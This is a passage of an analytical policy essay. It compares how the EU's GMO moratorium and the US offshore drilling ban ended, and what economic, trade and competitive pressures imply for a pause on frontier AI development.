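The governments could also argue that the EU had not met all their conditions. GMWatch's *European Union remains GM free* (2002) reports that in October 2002 Charles Goerens of Luxembourg said the moratorium would stay while traceability, labelling and liability remained unaddressed. None of the three new laws made producers liable for damage. Public confidence had not returned either, if that was the aim. Castle's report for The Independent, *Europe allows GM sweetcorn amid fears of a US trade war* (2004), cites polls in which up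 to 70 per cent of people opposed GM food. Byrne answered that food safety was no longer the issue, because labels let shoppers decide for themselves.

The claim that the moratorium ended when better rules arrived is therefore convincing only for the Commission. Most of the governments that had started the moratorium would have continued it. Some ministers may not have minded losing, since they could vote against GM sweetcorn and leave the Commission to take the blame at home for approving it. Byrne rejected the idea that a decision without a majority in the Council, and against public opinion, could worsen the EU's democratic deficit, saying that the Commission had fully respected the EU's democratic system.

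The Commission had this power throughout the moratorium. In July 2000 it called the moratorium illegal and proposed to restart approvals. Reuters reported that the Commission planned to apply the labelling and tracing rules as soon as governments and Parliament agreed on them, before they took legal effect. A year later it hoped that its new proposals would end the moratorium before 2003, according to Agence Europe's *With its proposals on labelling and traceability of foodstuffs containing GMOs* (2001). In October 2001 ministers refused to end it, despite what BioWorld described as a vigorous plea from Wallström. The Commission did not override them.

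The EU ended the moratorium in 2004. By then its labelling and tracing laws were in force, and it was defending itself at the WTO.

### How scholars explain the moratorium and its end

Research on the dispute mostly looks for the moratorium's causes inside Europe. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, argues that Europe and the United States treated GMOs so differently largely because the politics of risk had recently changed in Europe. Seifert adds that Europe gave up little by refusing crops designed to raise yields or cut costs, because its farm policy was trying to shrink surpluses, whereas American farming competes on the world market and needs every gain in productivity.

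Pollack and Shaffer's *When Cooperation Fails* (2009) describes GMO regulation on both sides of the Atlantic as politicised, entrenched and path-dependent, meaning that early choices made it harder to change course later. According to *Who Decides and Why?* (2010), a review on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the book examines why so many international and bilateral efforts failed to settle the dispute. The review also credits international institutions with managing the dispute well enough to prevent a trade war.

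The book's argument about path dependence makes it less likely that a WTO complaint could have forced the EU to abandon its policy. The EU kept the policy and resumed approvals under stricter laws that the United States disliked. But path dependence explains why the EU kept a restrictive system better than it explains why the Commission approved a product when it did, in May 2004. The book's thesis could be true even if the lawsuit changed the timing of approvals without changing the system.

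An earlier paper by the same two scholars, *Regulating Between National Fears and Global Disciplines* (Shaffer and Pollack 2004), gives outside pressure a larger role. It describes EU policy as challenged from below by national revolts against individual GM products and from above by WTO complaints. To satisfy Washington, the Commission would have had to override several governments, whose demands it could not meet without breaking the EU's own approval law.

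Skogstad's *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* also finds two forces, but in her account the WTO's influence did not depend on a threat of tariffs. A crisis of legitimacy in the EU weakened unelected officials and strengthened groups that spoke for consumers. Meanwhile, WTO rules helped supporters of biotechnology, who claimed that science could establish the risks of GMOs. Trade law could therefore have influenced European policy long before anyone sued, by giving these supporters a better argument. If so, Europe's own reasons and outside pressure may not be fully separate, because some Europeans had adopted the WTO's standard as their own.

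There is also disagreement about what ended. Lieberman and Gray's 2006 article in *Environmental Politics* is titled *The so-called 'moratorium'* and subtitled "a study in ambiguity". The Commission's own statements were ambiguous too. On the day of the American complaint, Trade Commissioner Pascal Lamy referred to a "so-called 'moratorium'" and said that the EU was processing applications (Times Higher Education, *European Commission regrets US decision to file WTO case on GMOs*, 2003). In May 2004, the EU's lawyers were still denying that a moratorium existed. The Commission's explanation of why it ended the moratorium therefore contradicts its legal defence, which is one reason not to take either at face value.

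### A lawsuit that Europe saw coming

The dates of the laws show that the complaint did not cause them, but the prospect of a complaint could have. Seifert says that the United States sued "after years of forewarning", and Brack, Falkner and Goll called the case "long-expected" in *The next trade war?* (2003). The Commission had trade law in mind by July 2000 at the latest. According to Seifert, it chose its plan to restart approvals partly to show the United States and the WTO that it was following proper legal practice, and partly because the governments had left it little alternative. In October 2001 Byrne promoted the new laws in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington (European Sources Online, *Genetically modified organisms*, 2001).

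On this view, the Commission proposed labelling and tracing laws because it needed to end the moratorium before someone challenged it, and governments might agree to end it only in exchange for stricter laws.

The slow pace of the laws suggests that the threat did not hurry them much. The Commission did not propose the two regulations until July 2001, although people in Brussels had expected them since the previous autumn, according to Agence Europe's *Commission to present two proposals on Wednesday on labelling and traceability* (2001). The regulations then took almost three years to come into effect. Christopher Padilla, an American trade official, complained at a forum in February 2003 that Europe had been saying for four years that the end of the moratorium was "just around the corner", according to Agres's *Trans-Atlantic food fight*.

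Byrne made another such promise the day before the complaint. He told the news agency AFP that by the time a case reached a WTO panel the moratorium "will be history", a remark the American government quoted in a rebuttal reprinted by Times Higher Education (2003). But the WTO set up its panel almost nine months before the first approval. His confidence still suggests that the Commission already had a plan to end the moratorium. However, he knew that a suit was likely, and officials facing a suit have reason to call it unnecessary.

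After the approval, Kim Nill, a lobbyist for the American Soybean Association, argued that the Commission had chosen Bt-11 for show. Nill said that under WTO rules a single approval was enough to stop the EU from counting as an obstacle, and that the EU knew Syngenta would not actively market the sweetcorn in Europe. Lamp, in *Biotech*, quotes a Syngenta spokeswoman as saying that the product was not commercially significant there. Nill was wrong about the law, since the panel later found undue delay for 24 products. But the Commission did see an advantage at the WTO. Asked about the American case on the day of the approval, Byrne said the effect would be positive, because the complainants had accused the EU of delaying its own legislation. Officials also told Castle that blocking GM imports any longer would have helped the Americans.

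These remarks show that the Commission knew the approval would help its defence, but not that it acted for that reason. Domestic considerations also made Bt-11 the easiest product to approve. The EU's scientists had cleared it, the grain was already in European food, and no European farmer would be allowed to plant it.

The Commission's internal records could be better evidence than its public statements for choosing between the two accounts. The most useful would be the file on Bt-11 between the scientific opinion of April 2002 and the vote of December 2003, especially anything showing who decided to call the vote and when. A timetable from before May 2003 that scheduled the vote for when the new regulations were ready would support the Commission's account. If the plan first appeared after the complaint, or if the trade department had pressed for it over the objections of the health and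 environment departments, the WTO case would look much more important. The advice of the Commission's lawyers might also show whether "legally indefensible" referred to European law, which the Commission had been citing since 2000, or to the case it was about to argue in Geneva.

Records from the national capitals could explain governments' votes but would leave the Commission's motives open. Italy's instructions to its delegates in December 2003 and April 2004, for example, could show whether the labelling rules, fear of tariffs or something else changed its vote. But approval did not depend on that change. If Italy had abstained again, the Council would still have deadlocked and the decision would have gone to the Commission anyway.

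## The case that much of the restraint outlived both moratoria

Both moratoria ended in law, but much less changed in practice. Since the drilling ban lapsed in 2008, no oil company has bought a federal lease off the Atlantic or Pacific coast. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU approved before its moratorium began. People who stress these facts argue that economic pressure ended the moratoria but left most of the restraint in place, because other obstacles had the same effect.

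The argument is stronger for some waters and some uses of GM crops than for others.

### Two and a half years without a lease sale

Congress had a good chance to restore the drilling ban in March 2009. Gasoline was cheap again, Democrats now held the White House as well as both chambers, and the previous autumn's stopgap spending law was about to expire. On 11 March Congress enacted a full spending law without the rider that had imposed the ban. This suggests that high fuel prices were not the only thing keeping the ban from returning.

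Hagerty attributes the change of policy to three aims that came together in 2009: more domestic energy, more federal revenue, and jobs in new ocean industries such as wind power. Another likely reason is that the ban's supporters no longer needed it. The Interior Department's leasing bureau can hold lease sales but does not have to offer any particular area, and it has often left areas out when a governor or another interested party asked. Days before George W. Bush left office, his Interior Department published a draft programme with sales off both coasts. In February 2009 the new Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, extended the public comment period on it by six months. Members of Congress whom the drilling issue had frightened the summer before could leave the matter to Salazar and avoid another vote.

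Barack Obama's administration then proposed to open some of the coast. On 31 March 2010 Salazar announced that he would go ahead with Sale 220, off Virginia, and consider leasing further south in the Atlantic and, if Congress agreed, in more of the eastern Gulf of Mexico. He left out the whole Pacific coast. On the same day Obama withdrew Bristol Bay, in Alaska's North Aleutian Basin, from leasing until mid-2017. Neither the rider nor a presidential withdrawal had covered that basin since 2007, so Bristol Bay had more protection after the moratorium ended than in the moratorium's final year.

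Twenty days after the announcement, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. Salazar cancelled Sale 220. On 1 December 2010 he reversed the rest of the plan, saying the department would not offer the Atlantic or the new parts of the eastern Gulf in its next programme, which ran to 2017. Hagerty reported that by May 2011, 31 months after the ban lapsed, there had been some preliminary work in the reopened areas but no lease sales.

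Public support for offshore drilling recovered much sooner. A month after the explosion, 50 per cent of Americans favoured more drilling in US coastal areas. By early March 2011 the figure was 60 per cent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011). Gallup attributed the rise to fading news of the spill and to turmoil in the Middle East, which had pushed up oil prices. Only about 500 people answered the 2011 question, so the true rise could have been several points smaller or larger. Support for drilling in the Arctic refuge reached 49 per cent, the highest since Gallup first asked about it in 2002 and six points higher than in 2008.

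By the spring of 2011 prices were rising and most people wanted more drilling, as in 2008, but the coast stayed closed because opening it now required either Salazar's agreement or a new law. In September 2008 supporters of drilling had needed only a refusal from Bush to end the ban. House Republicans passed a bill, H.R. 1231, to force the opening of more offshore areas, but it died in the Senate. Supporters of restraint no longer had a statute, but they could now keep the coast closed by not acting, at least for as long as they held the presidency.

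### Presidents of both parties close the coast again

Bush used his power over offshore leasing to lift the executive moratorium in July 2008, but later presidents mostly used the same power to put waters off limits. Obama withdrew the North Aleutian Basin again in December 2014, this time without an end date, and two years later he withdrew most of the American Arctic and a string of Atlantic seabed canyons.

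Donald Trump took office in 2017 promising to open nearly all offshore waters to drilling. In January 2018 his Interior Department published a draft programme of 47 lease sales, including nine in the Atlantic and seven in the Pacific, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program*. The programme never got past the draft stage. On 8 September 2020, eight weeks before the presidential election, Trump withdrew from leasing the part of the eastern Gulf that the 2006 law was due to release in 2022. He also withdrew waters off Florida, Georgia and South Carolina, and later that month some off North Carolina. He did this while his department still had a plan to drill off Florida. The withdrawals run from July 2022 to June 2032, according to the report's 2025 edition.

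Joe Biden's administration took over the draft, cut it in 2022 to at most eleven sales, and approved a final programme of three. In January 2025, two weeks before he left office, Biden also withdrew the whole Atlantic and Pacific coasts and the eastern Gulf from leasing. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back. It is unclear whether he had the power to, because the 1953 act does not clearly address reversing a withdrawal, though Bush had assumed in 2008 that a president could do so.

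The two editions of the Congressional Research Service's report give the number of sales in each plan.

| Plan | President | Gulf of Mexico | Alaska | Atlantic | Pacific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, January 2018 | Trump | 12 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 47 |
| Final, December 2023 | Biden | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Draft, November 2025 | Trump | 7 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 34 |

The Atlantic column provides the strongest evidence. Trump proposed nine sales there in his first term and none in his second, although he had just cancelled Biden's withdrawal and no rider blocked them. According to S&P Global, which covers energy markets, press reports had suggested that an earlier version of the 2025 plan included Atlantic leases, and lawmakers of both parties publicly criticised the idea. The White House did not explain the change. Atlantic governors had also generally told the department that they did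 not want sales. Coastal Republicans who opposed drilling had helped to keep the rider in force, and their successors seem to have deterred a Republican president from proposing sales even without it.

The proposal also leaves out Washington and Oregon, the North Aleutian Basin and a large part of the eastern Gulf, according to the *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development* page of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which then ran offshore leasing. It includes two sales in a southern piece of the eastern Gulf, in 2029 and 2030, but Trump would have to change his own 2020 withdrawal before the department could hold them.

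Congress made a similar choice in July 2025, when it passed a budget law requiring at least 30 lease sales in the Gulf by 2040 and six in Cook Inlet, Alaska, by 2032. Republicans controlled both chambers and could have required sales off Virginia or California, but they required them only in regions that the department had already been leasing.

### Whether anyone has bought a lease

The last Atlantic lease sale was on 26 July 1983 and the last Pacific sale was on 17 October 1984, according to a note on the 2025 draft by the law firm Liskow. In the Atlantic sale, the government offered 3,582 tracts in the South Atlantic, about 20 million acres, and companies took 11. In the Pacific sale, it offered 657 tracts off Southern California, and companies took 23. By September 2025 the Atlantic had no active leases left. The Pacific had 30, all producing and all dating from 1984 or earlier.

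In the autumn of 2026, the White House was still trying to reopen Pacific waters for the first time in more than 40 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026).

These numbers also make the moratorium itself look less important. In the last sales, held before the rider reached its widest form, companies leased only a small fraction of what the government offered, about one tract in 330 in the Atlantic sale. This suggests that a good part of what the rider closed would never have attracted many bids, though low uptake does not prove a lack of interest, since companies bid only on the tracts with the best geology.

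### The oil price of 2026

The 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran disrupted crude shipments and sent oil prices to four-year highs, creating conditions much like those of 2008. In early April Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded above $100 a barrel, then fell to about $95 after a ceasefire, according to Reuters' *US crude output to fall next decade on sub-$70 Brent price forecast* (2026).

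The argument about the coast had already reopened by then. The Interior Department ordered its new programme in November 2025, before the war, and wanted it in place by October 2026, according to its *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* (2025). In January it invited companies to name the areas off Southern and Central California they would like to lease, with the first sales tentatively scheduled for 2027. Reuters' *Trump administration takes first step toward offering new offshore oil drilling leases* (2026) quotes Matt Giacona, the acting head of the leasing bureau, on "a stronger, more secure American energy future".

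A month later, as the bureau began its environmental study of the California sales, Giacona said Californians faced "an energy affordability crisis, and inaction is no longer an option" (MarineLink's *BOEM Advances Leasing Process for Offshore California*, 2026). His argument is close to the one Bush made in the Rose Garden in 2008 and has the same weakness, since oil from a lease sold in 2027 would come years too late to help anyone with a fuel bill in 2026.

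Oil companies responded to the high price much less than politicians did. In August 2026 the government offered 81 million acres in the Gulf of Mexico (which it has called the Gulf of America since 2025), where platforms and pipelines already exist. Twelve companies bid on 330,000 acres, or 0.4 per cent, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). The March sale, the first after the war began, drew about $47 million in high bids, down from $279 million in December. A Cook Inlet lease sale that same March drew no bids, and the Interior Department proposed to try again early in 2027, according to Offshore Engineer's *Alaska's Cook Inlet Set for Fresh Offshore Lease Sale* (2026).

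The department now offers nearly every unleased block in the Gulf, so the percentage leased will always be tiny. Companies also have little reason to hurry, because they know there will be two Gulf sales a year until 2039. Still, in December 2023, when oil was cheaper, they took 2.3 per cent of the acreage on offer. Perhaps they expected few further sales under Biden, in which case the scarcity of leases may have mattered more to them than the price of oil.

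The federal forecast helps explain their caution. In April 2026 the Energy Information Administration expected Brent to stay below $70 until 2030 and to pass $75 only in the late 2030s. A new field off California would sell its oil in that market, regardless of gasoline prices in the year of the auction. A price spike can therefore change a president's policy within weeks without changing whether companies expect drilling to be profitable.

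### California as an obstacle

California's resistance is older than the rider, and federal officials evidently think it still matters. The Coastal Zone Management Act of 1972 lets a state with an approved coastal programme review federal activities and permits that affect its coast, and object if they conflict with the programme. The federal government can override some objections, but the procedure takes time. Any pipeline to shore also has to cross the state's own strip of seabed, and in 2018 California passed a law against new pipelines and other facilities there to serve new federal leases.

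In October 2026 the administration moved against the first of these powers. A draft federal review accused the state's coastal authorities of "unjustified hostility and political bias" against offshore drilling and oil projects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump wants to strip California of coastal protections* (2026). The review suspended future federal funding for the state's coastal programme and threatened to end the state's authority under the act. It made more than a dozen demands, including an official statement that California would "not categorically oppose" whole industries or activities, including offshore drilling. Legal experts told the newspaper that no administration had ever tried to take this power from a coastal state. The attempt suggests that the power is still an obstacle to drilling.

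The administration is also trying to cut companies' costs. It proposes to let them topple old platforms onto the seabed instead of removing them, which can cost more than $200 million for the largest platforms. Critics told the Los Angeles Times that the saving could encourage new drilling. In July 2026 the administration also merged the agency that sells offshore leases with the one that polices safety. gCaptain's *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* notes that the merger reversed a separation made after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

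### How much the lapse of 2008 mattered

Those who think the lapse mattered can point to the planned California sales. If the old rider were still in force, the Interior Department could not hold them, whatever Trump wanted. Ending the rider took a president's active hostility and an annual deadline. Now the Interior Secretary can open the waters through ordinary administrative work. He must send the final programme to the president and Congress at least 60 days before he approves it, but neither has to consent.

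They can also say that luck helped keep drilling away from the coast. Democrats held the presidency for twelve of the eighteen years after the ban lapsed, and the worst offshore spill in American history came three weeks after the first serious plan to open the Atlantic. If either had gone differently, companies might be drilling off Virginia now.

Luck does not explain Trump's first term, though. He favoured drilling, no rider stopped him from 2017 to 2021, and his party controlled Congress for two of those years. A programme usually takes two or three years to prepare, so he had enough time, though little to spare. Yet he closed more of the coast than he opened. The lapse removed a real barrier, but for most of the period since, coastal politicians and weak demand would probably have kept the Atlantic and Pacific closed with or without it. California in 2027 will be a harder test, because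 the administration has decided to fight the politicians there, leaving weak demand as the only restraint it cannot control.

### GM imports after 2004

In Europe the result was much more lopsided, with imports growing steadily while cultivation hardly moved.

When the WTO panel's draft ruling arrived in February 2006, the Commission called the claim that a moratorium still existed "self-evidently untrue". It pointed to more than 30 GM food and feed products it had approved for sale, some only the month before, according to CORDIS. Supporters of the American case answered that there had been few approvals since the complaint and that most applications remained stuck. The Commission's total almost certainly included products approved before 1998, which would make its record since then look better than it was.

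The number of approved GMOs kept rising nonetheless. In April 2015 the Commission counted 58 approved for food and feed, nearly all of them varieties of maize, soya, cotton and rapeseed, and it added ten more in a single day. Member governments were still deadlocked, as they had been in 1999. The Commission acknowledged that month that it had adopted these approvals without a qualified majority in favour ever since the 2003 food and feed law took effect. The approvals came because the Commission now used the power it had left unused during the moratorium.

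Farmers had good reason to want this. By the Commission's figures, the EU needed about 36 million tonnes of soya a year for its livestock and grew 1.4 million. Most soya on the world market is GM. A long halt to new approvals could have interrupted the supply each time American or Brazilian farmers adopted a new variety, and livestock farmers would have been affected within months.

European retailers, however, kept avoiding food that needed a GM label. In Reuters' *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed* (2006), Daniel Mittler of Greenpeace predicted that American companies would "not sell a bushel more of their GM grain" because of the ruling. He was thinking of European consumers, and he was largely right about food on supermarket shelves. For these products, the market had the same effect as the moratorium, and a trade panel cannot order people to buy them.

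### GM crops in European fields

The only GM crop that European farmers grow is MON810, a maize that Monsanto engineered to resist corn borers and that the EU approved in April 1998. Since the moratorium ended, the EU has approved only one other kind of GM crop for planting, the Amflora potato, whose starch was meant for industry. The Commission approved it in March 2010. Its German maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe less than two years later, and an EU court annulled the approval in December 2013.

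In 2013 MON810 covered roughly 150,000 hectares, about 1.5 per cent of the EU's maize, with more than nine-tenths of it in Spain. By 2023 it covered fewer than 50,000 hectares, all in Spain and Portugal, while farmers worldwide were planting around 200 million hectares of GM crops.

The EU's treatment of another insect-resistant maize, 1507, looks very much like the old moratorium. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 for permission to sell it for planting. In September 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. The Commission then sent it to the ministers, and in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it. That fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it, so the Commission was free to approve the maize, as it had Bt-11, but it did not. Monsanto had already announced in 2013 that it would withdraw its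 pending applications to grow new crops in the EU.

National bans closed much of what remained open. The panel had found the existing bans unlawful, but Adrian Bebb of Friends of the Earth pointed out in 2006 that member states had voted the year before to keep them. France announced a new ban, on growing MON810, in January 2008, the month the EU's time to comply with the ruling in the American case ran out. Germany banned it in April 2009.

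### The settlements and the 2015 directive

The complainants did not penalize Europe for this. Canada settled with the EU in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, both in return for regular talks about biotechnology and access to the European market. Neither settlement required any country to let its farmers plant GM crops.

The United States did not settle, and in January 2008 it asked the WTO for permission to retaliate. The EU disputed the amount, which called for arbitration, but within weeks the two sides agreed to suspend it. The United States kept the right to restart the arbitration, and the case led to no retaliatory tariffs. One plausible reason is that the cap on retaliation depends on lost trade, and with the EU approving new imports, American lawyers would have had to show how much trade the United States had lost to a French ban on planting.

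Directive 2015/412 then gave the national bans a legal basis. While a GM crop is awaiting approval, a government can ask the company, through the Commission, to leave the country out of its application. If the company refuses, or the crop is already approved, the government can still ban cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other crops. Its reasons must not contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment. Governments no longer had to argue on scientific grounds that a crop was dangerous, as they did for the bans that failed at the WTO.

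A transitional clause let governments apply this to crops already approved or awaiting approval. By the October 2015 deadline, 17 countries had asked to be left out, as had Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. The companies did not contest the requests. Supporters of the directive had hoped that governments free to refuse a crop at home would stop blocking it in other countries, but no new approvals for planting followed.

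The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for imported GM food and feed, including soya, in April 2015. The European Parliament had just let governments refuse GM seed, but it rejected the import proposal that October by 577 votes to 75. Critics warned that the opt-out would disrupt the supply of feed and bring back checks between member states.

### What the complainants had wanted

The American answer to this is that the moratorium did end in the respect that mattered. The three complainants sold grain, and their main grievance was that the EU would not decide on products they wanted to export. By that measure, dozens of import approvals are a substantial result, and the planting bans in Austria and France are a side issue. Even green groups that opposed GM food linked the change to the dispute, complaining in 2006 that the long wait for the verdict had already made the EU more willing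 to approve GMOs than consumer demand justified.

This is a good answer to the claim that the pressure failed. It also helps explain why restraint survived on planting but not on imports. A ban on imports cost foreign exporters and European livestock farmers money every year. A ban on planting mainly cost a few seed companies and the maize growers who had trouble with the insect, and most of those growers were in Spain, which never banned the crop. Few people with influence therefore had a strong reason to oppose the planting bans.

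The most serious challenge to this restraint came from inside Europe. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants altered with newer gene-editing methods counted as GMOs under the 2001 directive. Plant breeders and many scientists objected that the ruling would drive research abroad, and in July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate law for these "new genomic techniques". Negotiators for the Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025, which both sides still had to adopt formally.

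The deal divides edited plants into two classes. Plants whose changes could also have arisen through conventional breeding would be exempt from the GMO rules. Their seed bags would carry a label, but the food would not, and governments could not refuse their cultivation. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides could not qualify for this exemption. They and all other edited plants would stay under the existing rules, like older GMOs such as MON810, and governments could still refuse their cultivation.

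## The case that economic and trade pressure would end a frontier AI pause

Writers on AI have used the European moratorium as a precedent, but mostly to show how a halt might begin. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, compared it with campaigns against nuclear weapons, nuclear power and other technologies, and estimated after a few hours' reading on each that protest had raised the chance of a moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. A RAND report examined four earlier technologies, including genetic engineering, for lessons about AI. No published study seems to examine what the endings of the European moratorium and the American drilling ban imply for an AI pause, so the comparison has to be inferred from the two histories.

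The comparison also depends on what a pause would forbid. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a halt, describes a version in which governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. People could go on using existing systems (inference). This would spare most users, but not the companies and investors who have paid for the next generation of models.

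### Investors and growth

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). By the end of October their combined plans were $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. The table compares Fitzgerald's figures with each company's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending. The cash flow figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

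| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | Planned for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | |

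In the same quarter a year earlier, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over. They now have to borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Borrowing means more people would lose from a pause, because the lenders include banks and funds that own no shares in the companies.

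A pause in frontier AI would threaten more investment than either earlier moratorium did, and it would lower the value of buildings and chips that companies have already paid for. The drilling ban mostly closed waters where companies had built nothing, and the European moratorium held up seeds and foods that companies had developed but not yet sold there. Barnett observes that large investments now rest on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and lists this among the developments that make restraint politically harder over time.

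The spending also matters to governments because it adds to growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of that year, although it made up only about 4 per cent of the economy. That overstates AI's share, because the figure covers all computing equipment and software, and because much of the hardware is imported and so doesn't count towards US output. In 2026 the four companies plan to spend about $320 billion more than in 2025. By a rough calculation, that is around 1 per cent of US output, before subtracting imports and what they spend abroad.

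Spending adds to growth only when it increases. If the four companies repeated their 2026 budgets in 2027, their contribution to growth would disappear, and if they went back to their 2025 budgets, it would become a loss of about the same size. A president who agreed to a pause could therefore face a recession within a year, and voters would be right to blame the pause for at least part of it. In 2008 the drilling ban had almost no effect on the price of gasoline, but voters' anger about the price still helped end the ban.

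How much spending a pause would stop depends on its form. In *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing, Leicht expects that a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction would crash the AI market. A limit on training alone would do less damage, because the same chips can run existing models for paying customers. But frontier developers now use less than 40 per cent of their computing power to run models, by an estimate cited in Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column. Under a training limit, they would have to find buyers for the rest.

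Investors are also less united than the spending suggests. After the third-quarter reports, the four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent. Some shareholders might welcome a limit on every company, since no company would then fall behind its rivals by spending less. But investors sold because they doubted that the money already spent would earn a return, and a pause would add to that doubt.

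Companies could press on a pause through its legal design, as the opponents of the drilling ban did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such an agreement might end. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it gives everyone who wants the limit gone a single moment at which to lobby. The drilling ban's yearly expiry gave President Bush such a moment. If AI developers expected governments not to renew a pause agreement, they could spend its last months preparing to resume at full speed. If the agreement instead ended once experts judged AI safe, companies with money at stake would work to meet the test whether or not the danger had passed.

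### Users and employers

In 2008 American drivers paid more each week for fuel they already used. A pause that left existing AI systems running, by contrast, would deprive their users only of improvements they had not yet seen, and voters seldom organise over that kind of loss. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made delayed benefits its first objection to a moratorium when it answered the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The objection is reasonable, but few European shoppers missed the GM foods that the EU had not approved. Livestock farmers, however, would have missed GM soya because they bought it every month.

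A pause could push the price of AI up or down. If it discouraged companies from building data centres while demand kept growing, existing AI would become more expensive, and employers would face something like the gasoline bills of 2008. At first, though, developers could run existing models on the chips they had used to develop new ones. If inference takes 40 per cent of their computing power, using all of it for inference would multiply the supply by 2.5. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from renting computing power to other firms grew by 39 per cent at Amazon's cloud division and by 48 per cent at Microsoft's. If demand for AI grew that fast, the extra supply would last between two and three years. This is only an illustration, since cloud revenue includes much besides AI, but it suggests that users might not feel a shortage until a pause was well under way.

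Users would feel a pause much sooner if governments could not verify it. Barnett's plan relies on monitors that can distinguish training from inference. If rival states did not trust the monitors, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, which would end inference too. Offices, hospitals and software companies would then lose tools they use every day, and the comparison with gasoline would be fair. Engineers have built prototype monitors, but Barnett does not think they could yet withstand an attack by a government.

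Particular groups can also come to demand some of the benefits that a pause would forgo. The Townhall column urges President Donald Trump to cure cancer with AI before his term ends, and calls the goal "very doable". If a government made that promise, patients and their families would have something definite to lose from a pause. The columnist also asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay about AI's benefits. Pressure from patients will probably stay weak as long as the answer is disappointing.

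For now, voters seem to lean towards restraint. The same column cites a September 2026 poll in which a majority, Trump voters included, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and another in which 63 per cent thought the technology could destroy humanity. In May 2008, by contrast, most Americans already wanted more drilling. But the respondents in 2026 had not lost anything because of a halt. Opinion on energy exploration shifted within months in 2008, and support for a pause could fall as quickly if people linked it to lost jobs or smaller pensions.

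### Rivals and Anthropic's pledge

Competition would put more pressure on an AI pause than it put on either moratorium. Oil left undrilled during a moratorium is still there when it ends, but a company or country that pauses AI development can lose its lead to a rival, which may be able to use that lead to stay ahead.

In a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic had been among the most outspoken of the large developers about the dangers of AI, so its retreat suggests that others would also find it hard to keep such a promise.

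The Anthropic case is good evidence about a company acting alone. Anthropic could withdraw its promise without asking anyone, much as George W. Bush could lift his father's order on offshore leasing. A law that stopped every competitor at once would remove the reason Anthropic needed a lead. Consistent with this, Amodei called in September for slower gains in capability, and within days Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had backed him. They were willing to slow down together, though several companies also paused some work on their own in 2026 after safety incidents.

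A US law cannot bind Chinese companies. Finke assumes, from existing trends, that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. On the simplest reading, the United States could pause alone for about seven months before it lost its lead. Participants in a 2023 debate, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, called this a surgical pause, in which the leading country stops just before AI becomes dangerous and uses up its lead on safety research. But nobody knows exactly when that moment comes or how large the lead is. Some advocates also want a pause much longer than seven months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, says the research needed before development could safely resume might take decades.

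Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that progress in countries outside the pause would set a deadline for it. She expected political pressure to lift the pause to grow as those countries caught up, and governments would then find it hard to relax the limit gradually. Congress also faced pressure that rose towards a fixed date before the drilling ban ended. It could have restored the ban in 2009, and chose not to, but a government that had lost its lead in AI could not recover it by reimposing the pause.

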